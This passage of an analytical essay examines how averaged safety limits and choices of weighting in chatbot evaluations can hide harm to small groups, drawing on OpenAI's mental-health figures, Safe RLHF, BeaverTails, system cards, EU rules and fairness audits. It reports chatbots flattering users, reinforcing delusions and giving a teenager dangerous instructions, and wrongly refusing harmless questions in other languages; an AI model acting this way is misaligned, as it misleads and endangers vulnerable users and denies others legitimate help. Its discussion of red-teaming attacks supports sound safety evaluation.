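The flattery also reached far more users than a small group. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. A sycophancy test averaged over ordinary prompts would probably have caught this, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI's main failure was therefore to measure approval without testing for sycophancy before release.

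The reward resembles safety compensation in that a response could make up for a poor score on one signal by pleasing users more, but this offset is between goals and affects every user. OpenAI doesn't describe any limit on average harm in this training, so the episode doesn't test an averaged constraint. The decision to keep a somewhat sycophantic version for its technical skills is a closer parallel, because many users benefited while the worst risks probably fell on a few.

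### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* gave estimates for three groups. The table adds the number of people each estimate implies, based on the 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Implied people per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
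| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Some people belong to more than one group, so the total is between 1.2 million and about 3 million. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the shares hadn't changed, the groups would by then have included at least 700,000, 1.5 million and 1.5 million people.

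These groups are far smaller than language C in the three-language example. If ChatGPT gave a harmful reply to every message in all three groups, the overall harm rate would rise by at most 0.09 percentage points, less than a tenth of a 1% limit. To guarantee a harm rate of at most 1% for messages with signs of psychosis or mania, a limit on the average would have to be one harmful reply in a million. A 1% CVaR limit with a 5% tail could also be met even if every one of these messages got a harmful reply, because they make up only a five-hundredth of the tail.

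### Test scores before and after the model change

OpenAI published these estimates with results for a new version of GPT-5, which it had deployed on 3 October. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the approach. The next table compares automated grades for the new version and the 15 August version on difficult test conversations. The last column gives OpenAI's estimate of how much undesired responses fell in ordinary use.

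| Topic | Acceptable responses, August | Acceptable responses, October | Fall in undesired responses, ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27.3% | 92.6% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | about 80% |

About one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, so a random sample would need about 10 million messages to include 1,000 of them. OpenAI instead built tests of more than 1,000 conversations each, choosing conversations likely to produce bad responses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the two new tests, on mental health and emotional reliance, as built around cases that existing models handled poorly. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so the August score of 27.3% doesn't mean that 73% of people with symptoms of psychosis got a bad response.

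OpenAI's safety tests can exaggerate improvement because the company used the same definitions of good and bad behaviour to train the model and to track its progress, and chose cases where earlier models were weak. On the mental-health test, failures fell by 90%, compared with an estimated 65% in ordinary use. For suicide and self-harm, the figures were close, at 61% on the test and 65% in ordinary use.

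The new tests revealed a problem that the existing ones couldn't. On the 11 topics in the addendum that OpenAI could already test in August, that month's version had an unweighted average score of 81% and a lowest score of 65%. The same version scored 27.3% on mental health when OpenAI later ran the new test on it. OpenAI has since added both new tests to its standard checks before release. This gives each group its own score, as a worst-group constraint would require, but it protects a group only if a low score can stop a release.

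Clinicians also compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o on more than 1,800 responses. They found 39% fewer undesired responses from GPT-5 on mental health, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. heise's *ChatGPT* objects that OpenAI didn't explain why it switched to GPT-4o for this comparison. Because of the switch, the clinicians' results can't confirm the improvement over the August version of GPT-5. The addendum's scores compare the two GPT-5 versions directly, but they come from automated graders.

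### Objections to the figures

Estimates of how many people are affected depend on a system that detects signs of crisis, and OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. False alarms and missed cases both distort the measured rate, as with the judges in the language tests, and they matter more when real cases are this rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 would produce a rate of 0.01% even if no message showed real signs of psychosis. Georgetown Law (2025) criticises OpenAI for not describing its method in detail or committing to regular updates, and questions how independent the clinicians are. OpenAI says only that its figures are current best estimates that may change materially, and that later figures may not be comparable.

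The definition of a mental health conversation can affect estimates even more than detection errors do. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that published estimates may differ because they count different things. The researchers used one classifier to score 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, according to epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026). Conversations about mental health made up 0.21% of the total when the definition required an identifiable person seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% when any mental health content counted. These rates are uncertain because, in a check against human coders, only 67% of the classifier's flags were correct.

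Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. That would be 40 to 120 million of 800 million users. This is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, since most people who are prone to delusions won't show signs of psychosis in a given week. If the larger group sent 5% of prompts, a 1% limit on the average harm rate would cap that group's rate at 20%, but it would guarantee nothing for the smaller group showing signs of psychosis.

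OpenAI's figures also don't show how many people still get bad responses, because it reported the improvement in ordinary use only as a percentage fall. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania received one relevant response a week, about 20,000 would still get an undesired one in the first case and about 2,000 in the second. In *Moral hazard*, an essay reprinted in DT Next, OpenAI's former product safety lead Steven Adler argued that the company should prove its claim to have mitigated the mental-health risks.

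### Disclosures in 2026

The newsletter Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish new data within a year showing whether the harms had become less common. By December 2026, OpenAI appears not to have repeated its October 2025 estimates for all users. In September 2026 it released MentalHealthBench, a public test of how models respond to a wider range of mental-health conversations. In October it released its first report on use by teenagers (Chakarian, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, 2026).

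Anthropic analysed one million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance, according to *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*. Most people who ask for such guidance are probably not in crisis, so this figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's estimates.

The best comparison between developers comes from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 versions of models from eight or more companies. OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulated users more realistic by scanning a week of real chats and sharing anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves (Fried and Mills 2026, *AI safety gaps*).

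The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. This supports OpenAI's claim that newer models are safer, though they still differ widely. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, so those models may have behaved differently in the apps people used. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these rates don't estimate how often real users have their delusions reinforced.

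### Individual cases and causes

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional episodes involving various chatbots. These collections show that serious cases occur but not how often, because people choose whether to come forward and nobody outside the companies knows how many similar conversations ended without a crisis.

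In chat logs from 19 people, containing nearly 400,000 messages, researchers found that users and chatbots both contributed to delusions, and that a chatbot could keep a delusion going after the user had started it. Without similar logs from people who didn't develop delusions, it's hard to tell how much the chatbots changed the outcome.

A chatbot's effect is even harder to establish in a single case. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before the failed update, and died in April. The chatbot periodically suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him dangerous instructions. The messages are direct evidence that the chatbot responded harmfully, but they can't show what would have happened if it hadn't.

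Larger studies also leave it unclear whether chatbot use caused the harm. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

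## Documents that show who chooses the averaging distribution

A developer can change a model's average harm rate without changing the model, by choosing different prompts to average over. For chatbots, the developer nearly always makes that choice. Published papers and company documents show how some developers have made it.

### The same model under three sets of weights

In the three-language example, the model's harm rates are 0.5% in language A, 2% in B and 40% in C. The overall figure of 0.955% weights each language by its share of prompts. Suppose speakers of A, B and C make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the people the model affects. These shares can differ from the shares of prompts because speakers of A use the model more. If everyone affected is a user, the average speaker of A sends about 14 times as many prompts as the average speaker of C.

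| Weights | A / B / C | Average harm rate | Highest rate in C that would pass a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 95% / 4% / 1% | 0.955% | 44.5% |
| People affected | 70% / 20% / 10% | 4.75% | 2.5% |
| Equal | a third each | 14.2% | 0.5% |

In the last column, the rates in A and B stay the same. To pass with equal weights, the model would have to be as safe in C as it is in A, but with traffic weights it could become even more dangerous in C and still pass.

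A small change in the weights can also change the verdict. If C's share of prompts rose from 1% to 1.12% and the ratio of A to B stayed the same, the average would exceed 1%. A developer could report any average from 0.5% to 40% by choosing the weights, without changing any responses.

Giving C more weight weakens the guarantee for A. A model that caused harm 3% of the time in A and never in B or C would meet a 1% limit with equal weights. At current traffic it would produce 285 harmful responses per 10,000 prompts, three times as many as the original model.

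### How the Safe RLHF researchers mixed their prompts

Dai and colleagues changed the mix of training prompts at the start of each of their three rounds, balancing four kinds: prompts unrelated to safety, safety prompts the model already handled well, safety prompts it still failed, and attacks that team members wrote. The first-round prompts came mainly from public datasets. The model soon solved most of the safety prompts among them, so before the second and third rounds the researchers attacked the newest version and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. In some attacks they asked the model to play a role, and in others to list the advantages of something harmful.

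Adding prompts that the model fails has the same effect as lowering the limit. Suppose each prompt the model fails has a cost of +6 and every other prompt has a cost of −8. If the limit on the average cost is −3, the model meets it when it fails 35% of the prompts and exceeds it when it fails 36%. Dai and colleagues both added such prompts and lowered the limit in the second round.

This resembles Group DRO done by hand, since it moves weight towards whatever the model handles worst. But it helps only the people whose problems the researchers find. The attacks Dai and colleagues print are all in English, and a language nobody on the team tried would have kept a weight of zero.

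The same team built the test set. It combined prompts written for the 14 harm categories, public prompts kept out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. Including the attacks made the test harder, to the researchers' credit, but the harm rates on this set don't estimate how often ordinary users would have received harmful responses.

The researchers also had a strong influence on what counted as harmful. A local annotation company started with about 200 candidates, and 70 of them passed a test that required at least 90% agreement with the researchers' answers. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of each batch of labels and accepted the batch only if at least 90% of those labels matched their own. This kept the labels consistent, but it also screened out people whose idea of harm differed from the researchers'. Dai and colleagues partly recognized this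 danger, since one reason they gave for not requiring complete agreement was that it could add their own biases to the data.

### The prompts that later papers inherited

Later researchers often reused this group's data instead of choosing their own. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset that the RAD experiment used. It contains 16,851 prompts from two earlier collections of questions meant to provoke harmful responses, one of which came from Anthropic. Ji and colleagues kept only the opening question of each conversation, so the average prompt is about 14 words long. They used Alpaca-7B to write the answers.

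The BeaverTails prompts are in English, and the people who compiled the original attacks reasonably wanted to find failures and weren't trying to represent a chatbot's users. A limit on the mean cost over BeaverTails therefore guarantees nothing to people who write in other languages or to English speakers who ask ordinary questions.

More than 70 crowdworkers, all with at least a college-level education and good English, labelled the answers. Ji and colleagues acknowledge the group's limited demographic diversity and say that similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the range of preferences in the data. They planned to recruit more widely through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork, although a more varied workforce would have been harder to hold to one standard. Dai and colleagues had considered the same two platforms but preferred a local company, which they could meet in person and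 supervise closely.

The mix of harms is also uneven. BeaverTails has far more examples of violence than of child abuse or animal abuse, so an average over the dataset gives violence more weight. When Ji and colleagues compared the safety of four chatbots, however, they used 140 prompts divided equally among the 14 harm categories. Neither weighting takes into account how serious each harm is.

One of their experiments shows that the method of combining categories can affect a trained model. They trained 14 classifiers, one for each category, and used them in place of the usual cost model. In one version the cost was the mean of the 14 probabilities, and in the other it was the highest. GPT-4 compared both trained models with Alpaca-7B. The version that used the highest probability won 64.5% of comparisons on harmlessness, against 59.1% for the version that used the mean, and was also the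 more helpful of the two. Averaging gives a low cost to any response that is dangerous in only one way. If the classifiers were certain that a response encouraged child abuse and found nothing else wrong with it, its mean cost would be just 7%. Ji and colleagues similarly suggest that the number of categories a response falls into is a poor measure of how harmful it is.

### What companies disclose

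AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic reports one rate for all the languages together, but doesn't list the number of prompts in each language alongside the result or explain how it weighted them.

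The t/p bound shows how far the rate of unsafe responses in one language could exceed the average. Without the instructions that Anthropic normally gives Fable 5.1 in the Claude.ai app, 5.33% of the model's responses to harmful requests were unsafe. In the app, 0.47% were. If each of the seven languages supplied an equal share of the prompts, the rate in one of them could have been as high as 37% without the instructions, but no higher than 3.3% in the app. Neither result covers languages outside the seven, such as Swahili, Javanese and Bengali, in which some other models have done badly.

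Anthropic reports results separately for its app and for the API, which other companies use to build products on the model. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe response.

| Where the model ran | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| API, without instructions | 5.33% | 3.66% |
| Claude.ai | 0.47% | 1.46% |

Fable 5.1 is safer on average if fewer than about 37% of the prompts go through the API, and Opus 5 is safer if more do. This comparison is only a rough guide to the risk for users, because companies that build on the API usually add their own instructions, and Anthropic ran the tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. Anthropic also graded strictly, and many of the responses it counted as unsafe discouraged drug use but included practical details.

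Anthropic scores some subjects separately, which can reveal problems that a single total would hide. On child safety, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.9% of single harmful requests through the API. In longer conversations, where a simulated user gradually pushed for harmful help, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 84% of cases, compared with 100% on Claude.ai. Anthropic's policy experts design these simulated users. The scores cover a type of harm rather than children as users, since Claude.ai accepts only adults.

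OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes benchmarks based on difficult conversations from real use, chosen the same way as those in the company's mental-health tests. The description doesn't name the languages or give each language's share. Readers can't convert the results into a harm rate for users without knowing how common each kind of case is.

For an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also piloted a test on conversations that broadly represented recent traffic, with identifying details removed. Such a test can estimate how often users encounter a problem, which the difficult benchmarks can't. But a language with 1% of the traffic would get about 1% of the weight, so it would still need a separate result.

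The clearest example of a named group in OpenAI's card is users under 18. OpenAI tested Astra against stricter standards for users it knows or predicts are minors, and scored six areas separately, including eating disorders, self-harm and emotional reliance. Astra did better than the previous model in all six. Scoring minors separately protects them better than a combined score for all ages would, but the results don't show whether Astra is equally safe for minors in every language, or how often OpenAI mistakes a minor for an adult.

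OpenAI already uses a stricter measure than an average when it tests models against attacks. In one test, an automated attacker gets a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. OpenAI could apply the same rule to languages, so that a model passes only if it meets the standard in every language.

Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro was much shorter. It gave a single figure for safety across languages, as a change from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and didn't name the languages.

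### What European rules require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers the data used to train, validate and test systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Where applicable, the data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the system will be used. Developers must look for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to correct them.

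Representative data doesn't guarantee protection for a small group. A test set with 1% of its prompts in language C matches the traffic in the example, but a 1% limit on its average still guarantees speakers of C nothing. Article 10's reference to groups of people could support weighting by people instead of prompts, but the article sets no weights and no limit for each group. Article 13 comes closer to what speakers of C would need, because it requires a high-risk system's instructions to include, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups.

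Article 10 becomes relevant to a general chatbot when a company builds it into one of the listed uses. Having many users doesn't by itself make a chatbot high-risk. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for most of the listed uses.

General-purpose models have separate rules. Their developers must document the data they used for training and testing, including its main characteristics and their methods for detecting bias. Regulators can request this record, but the public gets only a summary of the training content. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and concentrates on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over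 AI. Anthropic has a compliance framework that covers the code. A company could follow the code and still weight languages however it liked in its ordinary safety tests.

### Arguments for different weights

Traffic weights give the best estimate of how many harmful responses a model will produce. If every harmful response is equally bad, a developer who wants as few as possible should use these weights. They are also hard to manipulate, because the developer can take them from records instead of choosing them.

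Traffic partly reflects how well a model already serves people. Hashimoto and colleagues showed how a group can shrink when a system treats it badly, and its weight in the average then shrinks too. Cost also affects traffic. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that users of some non-Latin scripts pay up to 5.6 times as much for an equivalent exchange, because software breaks their text into more tokens. The distortion is even larger when developers lack traffic records and use web text instead. Arabic, for example, has about 335 million speakers but makes up less than 0.5% of web content.

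Weighting by people stops heavy users from dominating the average, because a person who sends five prompts a month counts as much as one who sends 500. But averaging harm rates over people can exaggerate the differences in how many harmful responses they receive. Language C's harm rate is 80 times that of language A, yet a typical speaker of C receives only about six times as many harmful responses, because speakers of C use the model much less. If the aim is to limit how many harmful responses each person gets, the developer should count those responses directly.

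"People affected" can also include people who never use the model. Lucas and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that writes ethnic slurs and anti-Chinese conspiracy theories in Javanese. The user who asked for this text may be satisfied, but the victims are Chinese Indonesians. Weighting by the language of the prompt would miss these victims, as would any method that counts only users.

A severity scale changes how much each response counts, but not the shares of prompts. It is appealing because instructions that could kill someone are worse than an insult, but it doesn't always favour small groups. Suppose that one in ten harmful responses in language A could get someone killed and counts 100 times as much as any other harmful response in the example. Language C's share of the total harm would then fall from 42% to 7%. That may be right if the scale is right, but people disagree more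 about degrees of harm than about whether a response is harmful. In BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful.

Equal weights give each language the same claim to protection, however few people write in it. They are simple to explain and make failures in small languages hard to miss. However, the result depends on how the developer defines the groups. If the developer counted two dialects of language A as separate languages, each with a harm rate of 0.5%, the equal-weight average would fall from 14.2% to 10.75% even though nobody would be safer. Equal weights also don't reflect how many people write in each language, so a developer who relied on them alone could make the model worse for millions of people to improve it for a few thousand.

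No set of weights serves every purpose. Weighting by traffic is the natural choice for estimating total harm, while a separate limit for each language removes the need to weight languages against each other. A developer can use both, but it still has to decide which groups get a limit and who judges what is harmful.

### Letting affected communities decide

In a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Lucas and colleagues argue that the people who speak a language should help define harm in it. They reviewed 207 studies of language model safety and found that 189 were entirely or mainly about English. Only 18 seriously tested languages with little training data. The review covered only publications in English, which may exaggerate the imbalance. But Lucas and colleagues think the review overstates the coverage of languages with little training data, so the imbalance may be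 even greater.

Besides fairness, they point out that some harms are hard for outsiders to recognise, such as slurs about caste in South Asia or coded language against an ethnic group in East Africa. Rules designed for English can also block harmless requests, for instance by treating a question about Muslim religious practice as extremism. In one of their examples, a chatbot refuses to discuss the Indonesian mass killings of 1965–66 with a student who asks in Javanese, but answers the same question in English.

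The paper's opening attributes the Javanese failures to GPT-5, but cites a 2024 study that tested GPT-4. The same study is the main source for the claim that harmful responses rise from 1% in English to 35% in languages with little data, and Lucas and colleagues say that other researchers need to replicate it. In more recent tests, several models were least safe in English. These results weaken the claim that speakers of smaller languages always face more danger, but not the argument that they know more about harm in their own languages.

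Stronger evidence comes from safety training itself. It reduced Llama 2's harm rate from 77.4% to 35.6% in languages with a lot of data, and from 80.4% to 57.0% in languages with little. The first drop is almost twice as large. We would expect this gap if developers chose the safety data mainly with the first group in mind, although the model's weaker grasp of the other languages could also explain it.

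Lucas and colleagues propose common rules for harms that are serious everywhere, such as sexual abuse of children and instructions for weapons, and local rules for the rest. For each language and region, developers would report how often attacks succeed and how often the model refuses legitimate requests. They would also publish the gap between English and each of the other languages, including the largest. About 20 to 25 languages would be enough for a first sample if they included some with very little data.

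The choice of which errors to count matters too. In an experiment with 50 dialects of English, Lucas and colleagues trained safety filters on dialect data until overall accuracy differed by no more than 0.2 points between standard American English and the other dialects. But the filters still missed harmful content more often for six dialect communities, by about 6 points, a gap that overall accuracy did not show.

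Another option is to translate every prompt into English and apply the English rules. This catches obvious violations and would save developers from building a separate filter for each language. Lucas and colleagues reply that translation adds cost and delay, gives attackers a new target, and often removes the context that makes a phrase threatening or harmless. Relying on the English rules would also leave English speakers to decide what counts as harm for everyone else.

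Handing decisions to communities raises its own problems, including consent. Lucas and colleagues say that a community must be free to withhold its language data, and point to Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control of theirs. But an averaged constraint gives no guarantee for a language that is missing from the training prompts. A community might therefore have to choose between control over its data and protection from the model, unless the developer accepted prompts from the community and used them only for testing.

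It is also unclear who speaks for a community. Lucas and colleagues report that at least 22 countries require automated moderation to remove speech that their governments dislike, and they hope that measuring wrongful refusals will discourage censorship. But they define a wrongful refusal as one that breaks a policy set by the community. If a government wrote that policy, a chatbot could refuse every question about a massacre without any of those refusals counting as wrongful.

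Even a fair process for defining harm would leave the weights undecided. Speakers of language C could write the rules for judging responses in C, and the developer could then give C a weight of 1% in the average. To protect themselves, these speakers would also need a say in how much their language counts, or a separate limit that the developer couldn't offset with safer responses to other people.

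## How the choice of distribution can be audited

A separate limit for language C would help its speakers only if someone outside the company could check that the model met it. How hard this is to check depends mainly on how many test prompts are in C.

### How many prompts an audit needs

An auditor who wants 95% confidence that a group's harm rate is below 1% needs the 299 harmless responses in a row mentioned earlier, because a group with a rate of exactly 1% would produce such a run just under 5% of the time. At the same confidence level, n harmless responses in a row rule out rates above about 3/n.

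An auditor who samples at random from all prompts would need about 30,000 to get 300 in language C on average, and about 33,000 to get at least 300 in C 95% of the time. An auditor who samples directly from prompts in C needs only 300. It therefore makes sense to sample each group separately and use the groups' shares only to combine the results.

An auditor who checks many groups needs more prompts for each one. If 100 groups all had harm rates of exactly 1%, about five of them would pass a 299-prompt test by luck. To keep the chance of even one such mistake at 5%, the auditor must cut each group's chance of passing by luck to 0.05%, which takes about 760 prompts per group, or 76,000 in total.

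Requiring zero harmful responses can also fail a model that meets the limit. Language A's harm rate of 0.5% is well within the limit, but a model with that rate would pass a 299-prompt test only 22% of the time. If the auditor instead sent about 1,950 prompts and allowed up to 12 harmful responses, the confidence would be the same and this model would pass about 80% of the time.

Finding a severe problem takes far fewer prompts. At language C's harm rate of 40%, six prompts have a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful response. A single harmful response is only a warning sign, because six prompts would also produce at least one about 6% of the time in a group with a 1% rate. The auditor could instead use ten prompts and require at least two harmful responses. That test would still catch the 40% rate 95% of the time, and at a 1% rate it would raise a false alarm less than once in 200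 tests. So a few volunteers could discover that a model is dangerous in their language, even if they couldn't collect enough prompts to certify that it is safe. These figures assume that the judge recognises harm correctly, which is less likely in some languages than in others.

The calculation for 100 groups is more cautious than necessary when groups overlap, as speakers of C and minors do. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test data to see how much the results vary by chance. This gives limits on the performance gaps of many groups at once, even infinitely many, so an auditor can flag groups with problems and certify those without. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses a looser standard for flagging, which limits the expected proportion of flagged groups that were flagged wrongly.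 This suits a first screening, but it doesn't limit how many harmed groups the auditor misses.

### Groups that nobody has named

An auditor can check every group on a list and still miss unfair treatment of people who belong to two of them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, in a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Its acceptance rate is 50% for men, for women, for Black people and for white people, yet it rejects every Black woman and every white man. The paper calls this fairness gerrymandering, and it can happen by accident or by design.

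Each added yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups and the time needed to check them one at a time. Thirty attributes define more than a billion groups. The data needed grows much more slowly, because each prompt counts towards many groups. By the same calculation as before, certifying a billion groups at once would take about 2,400 prompts in each, only eight times as many as for a single group. But groups that combine many attributes are usually tiny, so few of them would have that many prompts.

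Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for a badly treated group is essentially the same problem as learning to predict whom a system treats badly. Suppose half of all responses are unsafe, and a group with 10% of the prompts has an unsafe rate of 80%. A rule that predicts "unsafe" for this group and "safe" for everyone else is right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Conversely, if an auditor trains a model to predict unsafe responses from users' attributes and it beats guessing, the cases it labels "unsafe" form a group with an above-average unsafe rate.

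This equivalence implies that no efficient method can solve the problem for every distribution, even when the groups are simple combinations of attributes, under assumptions that were standard in complexity theory at the time. In practice, ordinary learning methods often work well on such problems. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to find unfairly treated groups, defined by 18 protected attributes, in a dataset on communities and crime. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) gives an efficient method with guarantees for a variant of the problem, but proves strong limits on extending it to richer families of groups. Finding a harmed group is good evidence of a problem, but without such a guarantee, failing to find one is weak evidence of safety.

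No audit can protect every possible subgroup. If a model ever responds harmfully, the prompts that received harmful responses form a group with a harm rate of 100%. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance what kinds of description can define a group.

Small groups can still lose out after that decision. Kearns and colleagues measure unfairness by multiplying a group's share by the gap between its rate and the overall rate. If the outcome is harm, language C in the three-language model scores 1% × 39%, or 0.39%, slightly less than language A's 0.43%. With a tolerance of 1%, a model could harm speakers of C every time and still pass. Kearns and colleagues say they need this allowance because estimates for very small groups are unreliable. That is true of a random sample, but an auditor who collects extra prompts in C doesn't need the allowance.

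#### Multicalibration

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) argue that a predictor should be guaranteed accurate for every group that an efficient computation could identify from the available data, provided the group makes up at least a share γ of the population. They call such a predictor multicalibrated. If it gives some of a group's prompts a 5% chance of a harmful response, about 5% of those prompts should get one. The same should hold for its other predictions in every eligible group.

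The multicalibration algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues starts with a rough predictor, looks for a group in which some of its predictions are wrong on average, corrects them and repeats. The theoretical data requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is also proportional to 1/γ^1.5, where γ is the minimum share of the population a group can have. Lowering that share from 10% to 1% therefore multiplies the requirement by about 32. In the worst case, the search for groups is as hard as the one Kearns and colleagues studied. However, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration barely reduces overall accuracy.

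An auditor could train such a predictor on a sample of judged responses and use it to estimate harm rates for many groups without listing them. But accurate predictions don't make the chatbot safer. If 40% of its responses to prompts in language C are harmful, a predictor that gives every prompt in that language a 40% chance of a harmful response is perfectly calibrated for the language. The method also can't detect harm to speakers of a dialect if none of the recorded attributes reveals the dialect.

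#### Practical search methods

Slice finding is the automated search for groups on which a model does badly. Early methods relied on labels already attached to the data, but as *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out, those labels often don't include the right categories. Newer methods need fewer labels. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Wald and colleagues used an algorithm to select errors that might belong together and asked an annotator to check them. In toxicity classification, the best versions identified several known groups with competitive accuracy using 2% to 10% of the available group-membership labels.

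*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) introduces SURF, a tool that needs only the ability to send prompts to a model. A user describes a failure, such as an unwarranted rebuttal, and SURF tries combinations of prompt attributes, moving towards those that most reliably produce the failure. It found unintended behaviour in several leading models. Outsiders could use a similar search to look for groups at risk, but they couldn't learn from it how many real users belong to those groups.

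Searching many groups for high harm rates also exaggerates the rates found. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 groups with 20 prompts each, and the true harm rate is 1% in every group. By chance, about 17 groups will have two or more harmful responses, an apparent rate of at least 10%. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the search for candidate groups separate from their validation. An auditor can do this by testing the suspicious groups again on new prompts.

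### Meta's audited average

Social media companies have more experience than chatbot developers with outside checks on averages. Meta publishes the prevalence of harmful content on Facebook and Instagram, which is the share of all views that went to content breaking its rules. Meta estimates this share by having at least two reviewers label each item in a sample of views, with a third settling disagreements. In the last quarter of 2021, the figure for hate speech on Facebook was 0.02% to 0.03%.

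The accounting firm EY examined that quarter's figures. Its opinion, published in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), was that Meta had calculated them fairly by its stated criteria and had suitable internal controls. Meta's management wrote the content rules, decided which posts broke them and defined the metrics. EY did not assess whether Meta had chosen the right average, and it gave no assurance about the rules or the labelling.

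The controls also concerned the calculation. Meta (2022) lists checks on collecting, processing, combining and reporting data, and on access to its computer systems. For instance, it computes the metrics at least twice and investigates differences of more than 0.1%. None of the listed controls tests whether views are the right unit or whether each language should have its own figure. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, Meta's programme manager Sarang also describes the result as covering the calculation and the controls, so Meta doesn't appear to have overstated it.

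The choice of average matters a great deal. By the t/p bound, an overall prevalence of 0.03% would allow a rate of up to 3% in a community with 1% of the views. Weighting by views also gives an offensive joke seen by a million people a million times the weight of a threat seen only by its target. EY warned that different but acceptable measurement techniques can give materially different results.

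Meta's measure also left out some languages and parts of its platforms, though it covered the parts that supplied more than 90% of views. If the remaining 10% had a hate speech rate of 1%, the overall figure would be about 0.13%, more than four times the top of the published range. Meta disclosed the gap in an appendix on which EY gave no opinion. EY's work makes it harder for Meta to misreport its chosen average, but it gives no assurance to people in an unmeasured language.

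### New York's hiring audits

New York City went further and required separate results for named groups. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools without an independent bias audit from the past year. The auditor calculates the share of applicants that the tool selects in each category of sex and race, and in each combination of the two, then divides each share by the highest one to get an impact ratio. Under an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

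The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules. In response to comments, it let auditors leave out the impact ratio of any category with less than 2% of the data, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate. Readers can therefore calculate the missing ratio, although most job applicants probably won't.

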